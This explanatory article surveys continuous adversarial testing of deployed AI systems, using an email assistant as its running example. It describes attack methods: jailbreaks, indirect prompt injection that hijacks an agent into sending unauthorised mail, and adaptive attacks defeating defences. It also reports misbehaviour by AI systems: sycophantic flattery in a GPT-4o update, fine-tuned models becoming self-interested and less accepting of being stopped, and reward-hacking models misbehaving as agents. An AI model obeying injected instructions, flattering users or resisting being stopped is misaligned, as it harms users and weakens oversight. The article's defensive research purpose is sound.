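# Ongoing adversarial testing of deployed AI models, applications and agents

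## What adversarial testing is, and the three layers it is applied to

Adversarial testing of an AI system means attacking it, with permission, to find its failures before other people exploit them. Most practitioners call this red teaming. The systems tested mostly run on large language models, programs that take in text (often images or sound too) and generate a continuation of it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *artificial intelligence red-teaming* in its glossary as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". It adds that the work often takes place in a controlled environment and with the system's developers.

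Testers start from a threat model, a description of who might attack, what they can reach and what they want. They usually imitate someone hostile, but Microsoft's red team also imitates ordinary users who run into failures by accident, according to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025).

### Benchmarks, penetration tests and monitoring

Adversarial testing differs from benchmarking, though people often confuse the two. A benchmark is a stored list of questions given to every model in the same form, usually with automatic scoring. *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), from the UK communications regulator Ofcom, contrasts this with red teaming, in which testers change their prompts as they go and focus on whatever looks weak. Results from two red teams are hard to compare because the teams tried different things.

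Benchmarks also report averages. An email assistant that handles 99 out of 100 hostile messages correctly scores 99%, but an attacker can choose to send the kind of message it mishandles. And benchmarks cover only harms that somebody has already thought of, whereas adversarial testing can explore new ones. For example, Microsoft's team connected a model to speech software and built a trial scamming system to find out whether newer models had become persuasive enough to run scams.

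Conventional penetration testing is more similar to adversarial testing of AI. According to NIST's *penetration testing* entry, testers target single components or a whole application to see whether they can compromise it, its data or its environment. They tend to find specific mistakes, such as a wrong access setting, which a small code change can often fix. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) points out that many of the best-known weaknesses of AI models have no known fix, and that it is often hard to tell why a particular failure happened. The difference is one of degree, because computer security also has flaws that can't be patched. The paper cites Spectre, a family of weaknesses in modern processors.

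Security and AI red teams have worked separately. Sinha and colleagues drew on a review of 69 papers about computer-security red teams and 99 about AI red teams. None of the security papers reported an attack on an AI component, and none of the AI papers reported the scanning and vulnerability analysis that security teams do routinely. Sinha and colleagues want to merge the two practices because a real attacker will target the weakest part of a system, whether or not it is AI. Others prefer to keep AI testing separate, with its own bug bounties and flaw-reporting centres, because they think AI is fundamentally different from software. The case for merging looks strong for products that include mailboxes and user accounts as well as a model, but is weaker when the only concern is what the model will write.

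Monitoring means watching real use. Ofcom lists user reports and spot checks of live answers as ways to do this, and NIST (2026) discusses field studies and incident tracking in a report on monitoring AI systems after deployment. Monitoring detects what users and attackers have done. A red team carries out attacks itself, so it can find one that nobody outside has tried yet, but it cannot tell how often anyone will try it.

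### Where the practice came from

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term "red teaming" to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. The RAND Corporation kept the colours in its Cold War simulations for the US government, where red stood for the Soviet Union. In the 1980s the National Security Agency used red teams to test classified computer systems, and in the 1990s organisations hired "tiger teams" to test their own systems in a similar way.

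The studies that brought the idea to language models date from 2022. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) cites the precedent of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft took down after hostile users provoked it into racist tweets. The team, at DeepMind, had one language model write half a million questions for a chatbot and used a classifier to pick out the offensive replies. The classifier flagged 18,444 replies, or 3.7%. Two parts of this set-up have become standard. One is the automated attacker, a program (usually a language model) that proposes attacks, sees the result and tries again. The other is the judge, the person, program or model that decides whether an attempt succeeded. When the team trained the attacker on the judge's scores, its questions drew offensive replies over 40% of the time, but it mostly repeated one trick, and 78% of the questions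 contained the same word.

Later that year Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, published 38,961 attacks that 324 paid crowdworkers had made on Anthropic's models. Anthropic's earlier tests with fixed questions had suggested that putting sample conversations of good behaviour in a model's prompt made it much safer. But when the crowdworkers attacked, models with these sample conversations were not significantly harder to break than models without them.

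Majumdar and colleagues argue that AI red teaming is narrower than the military exercise it came from. That exercise questioned a whole plan, ideally before anyone had built anything, while AI red teams mostly test a finished model and neglect the system and the people around it. How much that neglect matters depends on what the model is connected to.

### One email assistant, three layers

A company that wants an email assistant for its staff might start with only a language model, which its engineers reach through a programming interface. The model takes in text and returns text, with no mailbox or company rules. This is the *model layer*, the trained model with no product around it. A tester at this layer checks what the model will write, such as whether it will draft a convincing fraud letter for anyone who asks. Any harm comes from the text itself and from what people do with it.

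Next the company builds a product that summarises mail. It writes standing instructions for the model (summarise, keep to business, disclose nothing about other staff) and adds a component that fetches messages from the mailbox, filters on inputs and outputs, user accounts, and other ordinary software. Together these form the *application layer*, which can fail in ways that the bare model could not. Bullwinkel and colleagues use nearly the same product as their worked example. A scammer sends an email with hidden instructions, the summary then contains a malicious link, and the damage depends on what happens when the employee clicks it. The application can also fail for reasons unrelated to the language model, such as a mistake in the account software that shows one employee another's mail.

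Then the company lets the assistant send mail and change files, which adds the *agent layer*. The model now chooses a tool, fills in the recipient or file name, reads the result and chooses again, perhaps for dozens of steps. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) demonstrates an attack on an agent that operates a web browser. OpenAI's automated attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the planted email and, instead of writing the reply, sent the chief executive a resignation letter in the user's name.

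All three versions of the assistant may use the same model, but a bad output is an unpleasant paragraph in the first, a misleading summary in the second and a sent letter in the third. Bullwinkel and colleagues use two categories, models and systems, but the step from summarising to sending changes the stakes enough to justify a separate layer for agents.

### Jailbreaks and indirect prompt injection

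Two kinds of attack recur throughout the subject, and the easiest way to tell them apart is to ask who the attacker is.

A *jailbreak* is user input that gets a model to produce something it was trained or instructed to refuse. For example, an employee might coax the email assistant into writing a threatening letter. The employee is the attacker, and the victim is the company, the model's maker or the letter's recipient.

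In an *indirect prompt injection*, the attacker hides instructions in content that the system will read, such as an email, to divert the system from the user's task to the attacker's. An outsider needs no direct access to the assistant, only an employee's email address. The victim is the employee, who innocently asks for a summary of the morning's mail. When the target is an agent, the attack is also called agent hijacking, the term used in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) adds that jailbreaks mostly concern content that is harmful to the public at large, while injections typically harm particular users by leaking their data, altering their files or sending mail they did not authorise.

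*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection. Until then, researchers had assumed that the attacker was the person typing. Greshake and colleagues named email clients as a target and noted that an assistant that can read and send email could spread an injection from one inbox to the next, like a computer worm.

The attacks also differ by layer. A jailbreak is possible against the bare model, but an indirect injection has to be hidden in outside content. The email assistant is therefore exposed to indirect injection once the application starts fetching mail, and the injection becomes dangerous once the agent can act on what it fetched.

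### Why the model mixes up instructions and data

When the employee asks for a summary, the software combines the company's standing instructions, the employee's request and the emails, including any from strangers, into one long text. The model processes this text as a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts what comes next. It therefore receives trusted instructions and untrusted data in the same sequence.

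Older software had a similar-looking problem called SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a field on a web page and the database executes it. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which pass the user's input separately so that the database can never interpret it as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warns against expecting a similar fix for prompt injection. He argues that a database treats commands and data differently, but a language model only predicts the next token, so there is no separation to enforce and the flaw may never go away completely.

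Developers try to separate the sources of the text a model reads by labelling each part as coming from the developer, the user or a tool, and by training models to give each source its proper authority. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how those labels affect the model internally. They put identical passages of ordinary web text under different labels and trained simple classifiers on the model's internal activations, so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the label. Then they ran a short conversation about gardening, which included some of the model's own reasoning, and labelled all of it as user text. The style of the reasoning passages overrode the label, and the classifiers still rated them as the model's reasoning with 85% probability and as user text with 2%.

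The same measurement predicts whether attacks work. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, Ye and colleagues found that the success rate rose from 2% when the model's confusion about the source was lowest to 70% when it was highest. The email assistant can therefore treat a stranger's message as a request from the employee because it reads like one. Jailbreaks exploit the same weakness when the model mistakes a user's text for something with more authority. They can also work because refusal is a trained tendency, not a rule that software enforces.

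If David C is right, the problem is inherent to language models. Ye and colleagues instead attribute it to what present models have learned about sources, which seems to leave some room for better training, though they think current defences mostly memorise known attacks. For now, David C's practical advice is to treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", an assistant with privileges that someone without them can trick it into using, and to limit what it may do. OpenAI likewise thinks prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully "solved". Testers therefore have no single patch to check for, and have to find out how hard the assistant is to mislead and what happens when someone succeeds.

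### Fixed and adaptive attacks

How hard a system is to attack depends on the attacker. A *fixed attack set* is a stored list of known attacks that testers run unchanged on each system or version. An *adaptive attack* is one that the attacker develops or adjusts for the particular system and defences under test. The usual, though imperfect, measure for both is the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts, or of attacked tasks, that reach the attacker's goal.

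Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, tuning their methods to each one. The original evaluations of most of these defences reported attack success rates near zero, but the tuned attacks succeeded against most of the 12 more than 90% of the time. Two of the defences change the model's input, one by marking off parts of the text with delimiters and the other by repeating the user's request after the untrusted content. Fixed attacks from a standard benchmark succeeded against these two as little as 1% of the time, while an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers generous computing power to find out whether a defence could be broken at all, not how much effort that would take. Their results show that the near-zero figures were a poor guide to how the defences would hold up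 against a determined attacker, but they don't predict how often attacks on a company's assistant will succeed in an ordinary week.

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) reports a contest that is the closest thing to a public trial of the email assistant. Participants sent emails to a simulated assistant that could send mail, and tried to make it send a message nobody had asked for. They knew which defences were in place but could not see the assistant's replies. After the first phase, the organisers strengthened the defences and ran the contest again. Across both phases, 839 people made 461,640 attempts with 208,095 distinct prompts. Only about 3,000 of those prompts both got past the defences and triggered the email tool correctly, so any single email was unlikely to succeed.

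Abdelnabi and colleagues later replayed collected attacks on other models. On older benchmarks, fewer than 5% of attacks had worked on Meta SecAlign, a model specially trained to resist prompt injection, but 32% of the replayed attacks worked on it, and 47% worked on GPT-5 mini. The attackers had adapted these attacks to other models. When replayed, the attacks are a fixed set, and someone working directly against GPT-5 mini would presumably do better. A fixed set can also become outdated as models change. When Abdelnabi and colleagues had a program generate 500 new attacks from the patterns in the successful ones, 90 worked on GPT-5.4-mini and only 10 on GPT-5.2.

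Fixed sets are still useful. They take little effort to run, allow comparison between versions, and catch old failures that come back. A *regression test* is a stored test that a team makes from an earlier failure and reruns after every change. If the company's staff once found an email that made the assistant forward a contract, that email should stay in the set permanently. A *retest trigger* is a change or event that obliges the team to test again, by rerunning the set or by mounting new attacks. One example is replacing the model underneath the assistant.

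## Why a system is tested again after release

After the company has thoroughly tested its email assistant, fixed the problems found and released it, there are still four separate reasons to keep testing. The system will change, its surroundings will change, attackers will adapt to it, and heavy use will reveal failures too rare for the original test to catch. Freezing the software on release day would stop the system from changing, but would not protect it from a new kind of attack.

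### The system changes

Most companies that build on a language model send requests to a provider under a model name, and the provider can change the model behind that name. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), an early study of such changes by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5's rose sharply. GPT-4 also answered fewer sensitive questions and made more formatting mistakes in code. A red team might have welcomed the extra refusals, but nobody could have predicted them from the prime-number results.

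*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) reports a sharper reversal in a newer model. The researchers had a second language model play a user sliding into delusion or conspiracy theory over 20 turns. Graders scored the replies for helpful behaviour, such as pushing back or suggesting outside help, and for harmful behaviour, such as flattery or treating the delusion as true. The researchers ran these conversations in early October 2025 and compared them with an existing benchmark's mid-August results from the same GPT-5 endpoint (the address at which programs reach a model). Harmful behaviour outweighed helpful behaviour about ten to one in August, but by October the imbalance had reversed and was about as large. GPT-4o scored roughly the same both times, so a difference in procedure is a less likely explanation. The comparison covers only 14 opening prompts and relies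 on an AI judge, so the exact ratios deserve little weight. Although the change was an improvement, by October the August result described a model that customers could no longer reach.

Updates can also cause problems that the provider's own checks miss. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT and withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users as a reward in training. Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

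Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's stored tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' reaction. Its safety tests mostly concerned malicious users, and it said it does red teaming for frontier models and risky new products. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began a full rollback on Monday.

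The GPT-4o update had already passed the stored tests, so rerunning them would not have helped, and nobody had attacked the model. Someone with enough authority to delay the release needed to follow up a vague suspicion. The episode therefore supports exploring each new version more than it supports rerunning old tests on it. OpenAI also concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch".

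Customers change models too, many of them by fine-tuning, which means training a model further on their own examples, such as past support conversations. Qi and colleagues reported in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) that even harmless, commonly used examples can weaken a model's safety training, though less than harmful ones do.

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned two small open models on medical advice, varying the share of subtly harmful advice in steps from none to all. He then asked the models questions about whether they would seek extra resources for themselves, accept being stopped, and comply with harmful requests. To find out how much of the apparent drift was noise, he compared two sets of answers from the same model. Training on harmful advice made the models more self-interested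 and more compliant with harmful requests, far more than training on correct advice did. But in a preliminary run, the average score across seven traits did not change, because the drift was concentrated in a few of them.

One of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason step by step before it answers. With reasoning on, its answers looked normal even when three quarters of the training advice was harmful, and the drift appeared only at 90%. With reasoning off, it got steadily worse as the harmful share rose. Some operators shorten or disable reasoning to save money, which could expose behaviour that an earlier test never triggered. Kaplan used small models and caused the drift on purpose, so his results don't show how large the effect is in commercial products, but they do show that a change made only to cut costs can affect safety.

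Retesting in the wrong format can also mislead. Kaplan cites work by MacDiarmid and colleagues on a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks during training and then misbehaved more widely. Further safety training on chat-style prompts made the model look well behaved in chat tests, but it still misbehaved when acting as an agent.

### Its surroundings change

The email assistant can become less safe even if its model, instructions and settings stay the same. Suppose the company connects it to a shared folder so that it can answer questions about contracts. Anyone who can edit that folder can now add text that the model may read.

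Dehghantanha (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents, lists the people who gain access this way, including people who write web pages and documents, suppliers of add-ons, and intruders who have taken over a connected service such as a mailbox. An instruction typed into a conversation normally lasts for that session, but a planted document stays in the searchable index until someone removes it, and may do nothing until a user asks the right question. A malicious add-on can persist through its update channel. The connecting software also has faults. Dehghantanha cites a study that found 19 flaws that each let an attacker run code remotely, across 11 frameworks for building such systems.

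Changes to the data and tools around a model can cause problems without an attacker. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a legal assistant with a faulty data pipeline that refreshes its document index with outdated case law. The assistant then cites rulings that have been superseded, although the model itself hasn't changed. A supplier can cause similar problems by changing what a tool does or how its output is formatted.

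The way people use a system also changes after release, so a threat model that was reasonable at launch can leave out a use that has since become common. OpenAI wrote after the GPT-4o episode that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much a year earlier and had not made a primary focus. Flattery that is only irritating in an answer about spreadsheets can be dangerous when someone asks whether to stop seeing a doctor.

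Few studies have directly measured how a model's surroundings affect its behaviour, but Kirgis and colleagues did. They held the same kinds of conversation on ChatGPT's website and through the endpoints that OpenAI offers for evaluating the website's models. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the endpoint as on the website. GPT-5 showed more on the website, though the difference was smaller. The website may add filters and standing instructions, which could explain why the results differ, but outsiders can't check this.

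This compares two settings rather than tracking one as it changed. Most of the evidence for retesting is similarly indirect. It shows that a new document, tool or group of users can create a failure, but not how often that happens. A company probably has to judge the frequency from its own product. An assistant that gains a new data source every month needs more retesting than one that reads a fixed manual.

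### Attackers adapt

A defence usually looks best on the day its makers publish it, because they could only test it on attacks that already existed. After release, attackers can study it for as long as it stays in use. When Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 defences in October 2025, far more attacks succeeded than in the makers' tests, where the attack success rate had been near zero for most of the defences.

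The 12 defenses covered four approaches, and none of the four withstood the attacks. Each percentage below is the share of test cases in which the attacker eventually succeeded, not the share of individual attempts that succeeded.

| Approach | Defences | Result under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Wording the prompt so that the model keeps to its task or refuses harmful requests | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% for each |
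| Training the model on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, Meta SecAlign | 100%, 100% and 96% |
| Placing a separate detector before or after the model | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90% for the first three, 71% for PIGuard |
| Running a hidden check that the attacker is assumed not to know about | Data Sentinel, MELON | Data Sentinel bypassed in every case; MELON 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew its design |

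Nasr and colleagues used different tests for different defences, so the table can't be used to rank them. The contrast is clearer within a single defence. The makers of Meta SecAlign had reported that a fixed set of attacks against an agent succeeded 2% of the time, but the adaptive search succeeded 96% of the time in the same setting. Nasr and colleagues think that training on known attacks fails because a model learns to resist those examples but not the wider class of attacks. Detectors have a different problem, because many of the successful injections looked like routine office instructions, and a detector strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of legitimate text.

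More than 500 people also attacked some of the defences in an online contest. On a selected subset of cases, they collectively succeeded every time, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. A company that reruns only an automated attack may therefore miss weaknesses that a person would find.

These results alone do not show that systems need testing after release. Nasr and colleagues did not follow any defence over time, and a developer could in principle run an equally strong adaptive attack before launch. Developers should do so, but they can only use the methods available at the time, and methods improve. CAISI's testers, for example, raised the success rate against one agent from 11% to 81% by writing new attacks. A strong test before launch makes a later surprise less likely, but the company still has to repeat it when better attacks appear.

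### Heavy use finds rare failures

Some failures are present from the start but rare, so they can first appear after release even if nothing has changed. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a typical evaluation uses hundreds to thousands of queries, while widely used models process billions a day.

If every request independently has the same small chance *p* of producing a certain failure, the chance of seeing that failure at least once in *n* requests is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is one in a million, a test of 1,000 requests has about a 0.1% chance of finding the failure. Over a million requests the chance is about 63%, and a service that handles ten million requests a day will have ten such failures daily on average. A system can therefore show no failures in testing and still fail regularly after release, even if the model and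 the type of user are the same.

Jones and colleagues make use of the fact that real requests differ in how risky they are. They define a request's *elicitation probability* as the chance that the model's answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A model may refuse a harmful request almost every time and still comply once in several thousand tries. Estimating this probability, rather than recording only "refused", means a tester can learn something from attacks that failed.

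Most of the danger comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities, so the forecast focuses on those. Jones and colleagues convert each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), which spreads out the very small values. They then estimate the score that only one request in *n* exceeds. Among the riskiest requests, this threshold rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of *n*, so a tester can fit a line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extend it to a much larger number of requests.

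Researchers tested this kind of forecasting on older Claude models, using machine-written requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst case among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true figure 86% of the time. A developer can use forecasts this accurate to tell that a clean test result will not last, but not to predict exactly when the first failure will come.

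If such forecasts work, a developer can deal with part of the problem before release. But the method assumes that requests after release resemble those in the test, and its simulated attackers do not adapt. A product update, a new group of users or a cleverer attacker can make the forecast outdated. More testing can't simply replace the forecast, because a team that makes 1,000 new attempts a week would need about 19 years to reach a million. Such a team would probably do best to focus on requests that already come close to failing.

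### The Binance theft

In October 2026, thieves who had been preparing since June took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Binance said the attack involved a fake job interview, a tampered developer tool and one of its internal AI tools, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*.

In an interview with The Jerusalem Post, *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, head of the security company Cybore, says that on 20 October the attackers used the internal AI tool to help reach two more engineers' computers. The other steps were conventional, including a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad deployment permission, and Segal says "none of it required a model". He considers the attack new because the AI belonged to the victim rather than the attacker. Security staff have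 spent years asking what hackers can do with AI models, but have paid much less attention to what hackers can do with the AI tools companies give their employees. Segal calls this the first large incident to raise that question publicly.

Segal sells security software, and one incident is weak evidence of how common such attacks are. The attackers also may not have tricked the model, since an intruder who controls an engineer's account may be able to use an AI tool just as the engineer would, without prompt injection. But a company that tests only its customer chatbot would miss both kinds of attack. The threat model for an internal tool needs to include someone already inside, and testers need to know which machines and accounts the tool can currently reach, because that may have changed since it was installed.

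The theft is weaker evidence that repeated testing would have prevented the loss, because conventional security measures could have stopped several of the steps. Cabral (2026), in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used*, reports that Binance rebuilt systems and withdrew credentials linked to the affected engineers after the theft.

### Whether monitoring should carry the load

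Zhang and colleagues think companies should protect a system after release mainly by monitoring it, and should treat failures as a normal part of running it. Security teams already do this with ordinary computers, using software to record what happens on each machine and investigating anything suspicious. Zhang and colleagues propose similar records for 14 kinds of threat to applications built on language models. For an email assistant, the records might include which documents it retrieved, when someone last changed them, which tools it called and who approved each action.

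Zhang and colleagues call red teaming "intrinsically episodic and anticipatory". They argue that testers work at intervals and look for attacks that somebody has already imagined, so they will lag behind attacks that emerge only in real use. Testing more often shortens the intervals, but testers are still limited to what somebody has imagined. The GPT-4o update supports this second point. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and it recognised the problem after two days of watching how people used the model.

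Zhang and colleagues still accept that red teaming is necessary. They also admit that a monitor depends on a collection of suspicious patterns, which its operators must keep expanding in a process "akin to continuous red-teaming". Someone has to discover those patterns, preferably before an attacker does. A monitor that uses a language model or classifier to spot attacks is also much like the detectors that Nasr and colleagues defeated, so it needs adversarial testing of its own. The position paper by Zhang and colleagues does not measure how many attacks their scheme would catch.

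Monitoring also covers only the conditions that the system actually meets. Monitoring Kaplan's reasoning model would have shown mostly normal answers until someone turned reasoning off, whereas a tester could have tried both settings in an afternoon. An alert may also come early enough for the company to correct a misleading summary but too late to reverse a completed transfer of money.

Monitoring is better suited to finding rare and unforeseen failures, since no red team can match the volume or variety of real use. But when even one failure would be too many, testing is the better method.

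### Whether to limit the system instead

A more fundamental objection is that repeatedly attacking an agent is the wrong way to protect it, because there will always be another attack. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) argues that improvements in models and attack detection are likely to remain heuristic and therefore brittle. It proposes designing the system around an agent to restrict what the agent can do once it has read untrusted input, so that the input cannot trigger any harmful action.

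For the email assistant, this could mean that after reading a stranger's message, it can write a summary but cannot send mail. An injection might still fool the model, but it could not make the assistant send a resignation letter. The restriction would work even against attacks nobody has thought of yet, which testing cannot guarantee. If OpenAI is right that prompt injection is unlikely to ever be fully solved, this is a strong reason to prioritize restrictions over testing.

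Testers still have three jobs despite this objection. One is to check that the restriction exists in the running software and not only in the design. Programmers can make mistakes when they implement it, and the 19 flaws that Dehghantanha cites were in software that connects models to tools. Dehghantanha advises operators to assume that the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it, and warns that no single safeguard is reliable against worst-case inputs. A tester can start from the same assumption and check what the model can still access when it follows malicious instructions.

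Testers also have to check for harm that involves no forbidden action. The restricted assistant can still write a false summary, and an employee may act on it. Restricting tools would not have reduced GPT-4o's flattery either, because the harm was in the text.

Testing is still needed because the restrictions make an agent less useful. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* states that its patterns limit an agent's ability to perform arbitrary tasks, and that its aim is to "mitigate — if not entirely eliminate" the risk. Many people want an email assistant so that it will read and answer messages from strangers. If the company allows that, it again gives untrusted text a route to an action, and it needs to keep testing how easily an attacker can use that route.

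## Setting up a test: scope, attacker and environment

Suppose the company decides to let its email assistant answer strangers, and asks a red team how easily an outsider could misuse it. Before it starts, the team has to choose which parts of the assistant to attack, and whether to imitate a stranger with an email address or an intruder using an engineer's account. These choices determine what the results will mean.

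### Microsoft's scheme for describing a test

Microsoft's AI red team describes its tests in five parts. The *system* is the model or application being tested. The *actor* is the person the testers imitate, hostile or not. The *techniques* are the attack methods, which the team matches where it can to public catalogues kept by MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. The *weakness* is the flaw that makes the attack possible, and the *impact* is the harm that follows.

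For the email assistant, the system might be the current version with sending switched on, and the actor might be a stranger who knows one employee's address. The technique is indirect prompt injection. The weakness is that the model treats the stranger's text as the employee's request and the assistant can send mail without anyone's approval. The impact is that a confidential contract leaves the company.

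Separating weakness from impact is useful because the same weakness can matter a lot in one product and hardly at all in another. A model that is easy to mislead is a bigger problem when it summarises patient records than when it helps people write stories. Microsoft's team therefore recommends starting from the impacts that matter and working back to attacks that could cause them. The weakness can also be outside the model. In one of the team's cases, it was a flaw in ordinary server software.

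By October 2024 the team had carried out more than 80 operations on more than 100 products. About a quarter of the products were models, and the rest were built with models. Applications and features made up a little under half of all the products, and the remainder were split almost evenly between plugins (add-ons that give a model new functions) and copilots (Microsoft's AI assistants). These proportions reflect what Microsoft makes and don't show where failures are most common.

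### Published procedures

The *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025), published by the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation for software security, sets out four phases of testing in order. Testers first examine the model for problems such as bias and weak resistance to attack. Next they test the implementation, meaning the guardrails, the standing instructions and any documents the model retrieves. The system phase then covers the surrounding infrastructure and suppliers. Finally, the runtime phase covers how people and other software interact with the running product, including over-reliance, such as an employee acting on a false summary without checking it.

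These phases mostly correspond to parts of the product. The first matches the model layer, the second and third make up the application layer, and the fourth includes agents.

OWASP's newer manual, released in mid-2026, has eight phases (OWASP, *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation*). NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, describes them as stages of work, from planning to repair. The manual was still open for public comment in July 2026, so details may change.

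The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) also presents the work in order, as 15 steps in three groups: preparation, attack, and reporting and improvement. The table approximately matches OWASP's eight phases to the closest steps in the Japanese guide.

| Phase in OWASP's manual | What testers do | Closest Japanese steps |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and scoping | Agree on objectives, staff and rules | 1–5: approve, fund and plan the test, prepare the environment, agree whom to alert |
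| Reconnaissance and fingerprinting | Learn about the target's design and defences | 3: collect system diagrams and settings |
| Surface mapping | Chart every point where someone can reach or influence the system | 6–7: write risk scenarios and attack scenarios |
| Exploitation | Carry out the attacks | 8–9: attack and keep records |
| Persistence and escalation | Check whether a compromise outlasts one session or gains forbidden powers | No separate step |
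| Post-exploitation and impact | Find out which data leaked and how far the damage reaches | 8 and 11: check effects on the whole system, analyse results |
| Evaluation and reporting | Score the results reproducibly and report them | 11–13: analyse, review and report |
| Post-engagement and remediation | Turn confirmed attacks into detection rules and regression tests | 14–15: make improvements, follow up, test again if necessary |

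The manual's separate phase for persistence suits agents, which may keep a memory between sessions, because an instruction planted in that memory could outlast the conversation that introduced it. The Japanese guide focuses more on organisation. It requires the person who plans the attacks to be independent of the manager who develops the product, although that manager supplies information and makes the repairs. Otherwise, a manager with a release date to meet could steer the testers away from the weakest part.

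A company could use the 2025 guide to check that it has covered the whole product, and either of the other two to organise the work.

### Why the scope has to be written down

An early criticism of AI red teaming was that companies announced it without explaining what they had done. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer et al., 2024) compared six publicly reported exercises, including tests of GPT-4, Bing Chat and two versions of Claude. Their purpose was often vague, and they differed in what was tested, who did the testing and what happened to the results. The companies also did not disclose all of their methods. The paper concluded that presenting red teaming as a remedy for every risk comes close to "security theater".

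The sample was small and drawn from public material, so it may reflect what companies disclose more than how they test. Either way, if a company says only that it "red-teamed" its email assistant, a customer can't tell whether anyone tried a prompt injection or whether the assistant could send mail during the test.

Newer guides address part of this criticism. The Japan AI Safety Institute wants a written proposal that covers the purpose, target, threats, people, schedule and cost. It also wants the report to mention any high-risk attack the team decided not to run for legal or ethical reasons. OWASP's *AI security testing* page tells testers of agents to set minimum coverage in advance, including how deeply they will test each part, and to report every category of threat they left out, treating gaps in coverage as findings.

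These guides are voluntary, however, and the reports they describe go mainly to people inside the organisation. A company can follow them and still publish only a reassuring sentence. It can also choose a very narrow scope and report it honestly, which gives a result that is accurate but covers little.

### Choosing the system and the harms

Few companies can test everything at once. OWASP suggests starting with applications that are critical to the business or handle sensitive data, and notes that internal applications might be less risky than public ones. That is a reasonable starting assumption, but not one to rely on, because the attackers in the Binance theft used an internal AI tool.

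The Japan AI Safety Institute recommends testing the whole product, because a well-tested model from an outside provider does not make the surrounding system secure. The team also records where each component comes from, because this limits how the team can test it. For example, the team can read the code of a mailbox connector that the company's own programmers wrote, but it can usually only send requests to a commercial model, and the provider's terms may restrict how many. The record should include the exact model version, standing instructions, tools and permissions, so that someone can later tell whether the result still applies.

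Choosing which harms to test for starts with what the company needs to protect, such as personal data or trade secrets. In the Japanese procedure, the attack planner first explains to colleagues what might go wrong. Security and data staff then judge whether the attack is feasible and how far it could spread, and managers estimate what it would cost the business. Specialists in the product's field should also take part, such as doctors, pharmacists and health lawyers for a medical product. The group keeps the scenarios that are likely to succeed or would do the most damage.

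Each of these becomes one or more attack scenarios. The Institute breaks each scenario into three questions: whether hostile input can reach the model, whether it can make the model produce something harmful, and whether that output gets past the remaining checks and causes damage. If the email assistant's filter removes a planted instruction, the attack fails at the first question. If the model obeys the instruction but the mail server blocks the message, it fails at the third. A team that records only "attack failed" would miss that only the mail server stopped the second attack.

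### What the attacker knows and can reach

In *black-box* testing, the testers know nothing about the system's internal design, in *grey-box* testing they know some of it, and in *white-box* testing they know it well. The Japan AI Safety Institute considers black-box testing closest to an outside attacker's position, but white-box testing lets the team check more defences by tailoring attacks to them.

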